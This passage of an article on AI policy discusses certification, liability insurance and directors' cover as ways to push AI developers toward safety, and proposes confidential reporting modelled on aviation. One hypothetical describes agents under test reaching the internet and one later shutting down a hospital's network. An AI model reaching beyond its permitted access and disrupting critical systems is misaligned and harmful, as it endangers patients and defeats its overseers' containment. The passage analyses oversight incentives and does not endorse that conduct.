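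Weil objects that under certification without insurance, developers would be paying their own checkers. Manufacturers also pay UL to test their products, but he thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could injure, so they care whether the mark is reliable. An AI agent can harm strangers who had no say in which certificate its developer bought.

Connecticut passed a law in 2026 creating a pilot scheme in which up to five approved organisations may certify AI systems. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court, making claims cheaper to fight. An insurer would then have a reason to ask for a certificate even if certification did nothing to prevent accidents.

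### Safety reports and directors' cover

According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, who is now part of the White House task force on AI, thinks insurance could help enforce AI companies' voluntary agreement on safety controls. In a social media post about the agreement, he suggested that insurers might deny directors' and officers' cover over safety problems reported internally.

Suppose an engineer reports in March that agents under test can reach the internet. The directors do nothing, and when they renew their insurance in April they tell the insurer that they know of no problem likely to lead to a claim. In June an agent shuts down a hospital's network, the company's shares fall, and shareholders sue the directors. The insurer could use the March report to argue that the directors had misled it and that it therefore need not pay their legal bills or damages. Directors who feared this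 would have a strong reason to fix the problem in March.

AI developers would also have a reason to avoid putting problems in writing if a written report could lose them their insurance. They could ask staff to raise problems only in conversation, or have lawyers run every investigation so that the findings stayed confidential. Lawyers did much the same after cyber attacks, although the threat then was a lawsuit rather than the loss of insurance. Fewer written reports would leave the board, the insurer and any later court with less evidence of what had gone wrong.

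The threat may also be weaker than it sounds. Many directors' policies protect a director who didn't know about a problem, even if a colleague hid it. Insurers compete for large customers, who can bargain for terms that make cover hard to cancel. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in this market for a 2007 study and found that insurers did very little to monitor how their customers ran their companies. Denying this cover wouldn't compensate the hospital either, and it could leave shareholders with less to recover.

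Directors' policies already contain a better incentive, since a company can often keep its cover for a later lawsuit by reporting the underlying problem to its insurer before the policy ends. Insurers could extend this by promising not to use an internal safety report against directors who disclosed it promptly and acted on it, while still denying cover to those who concealed one. American aviation has a similar arrangement. Since the 1970s, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA have generally avoided penalties from the aviation regulator, and the system has collected more than a million reports.
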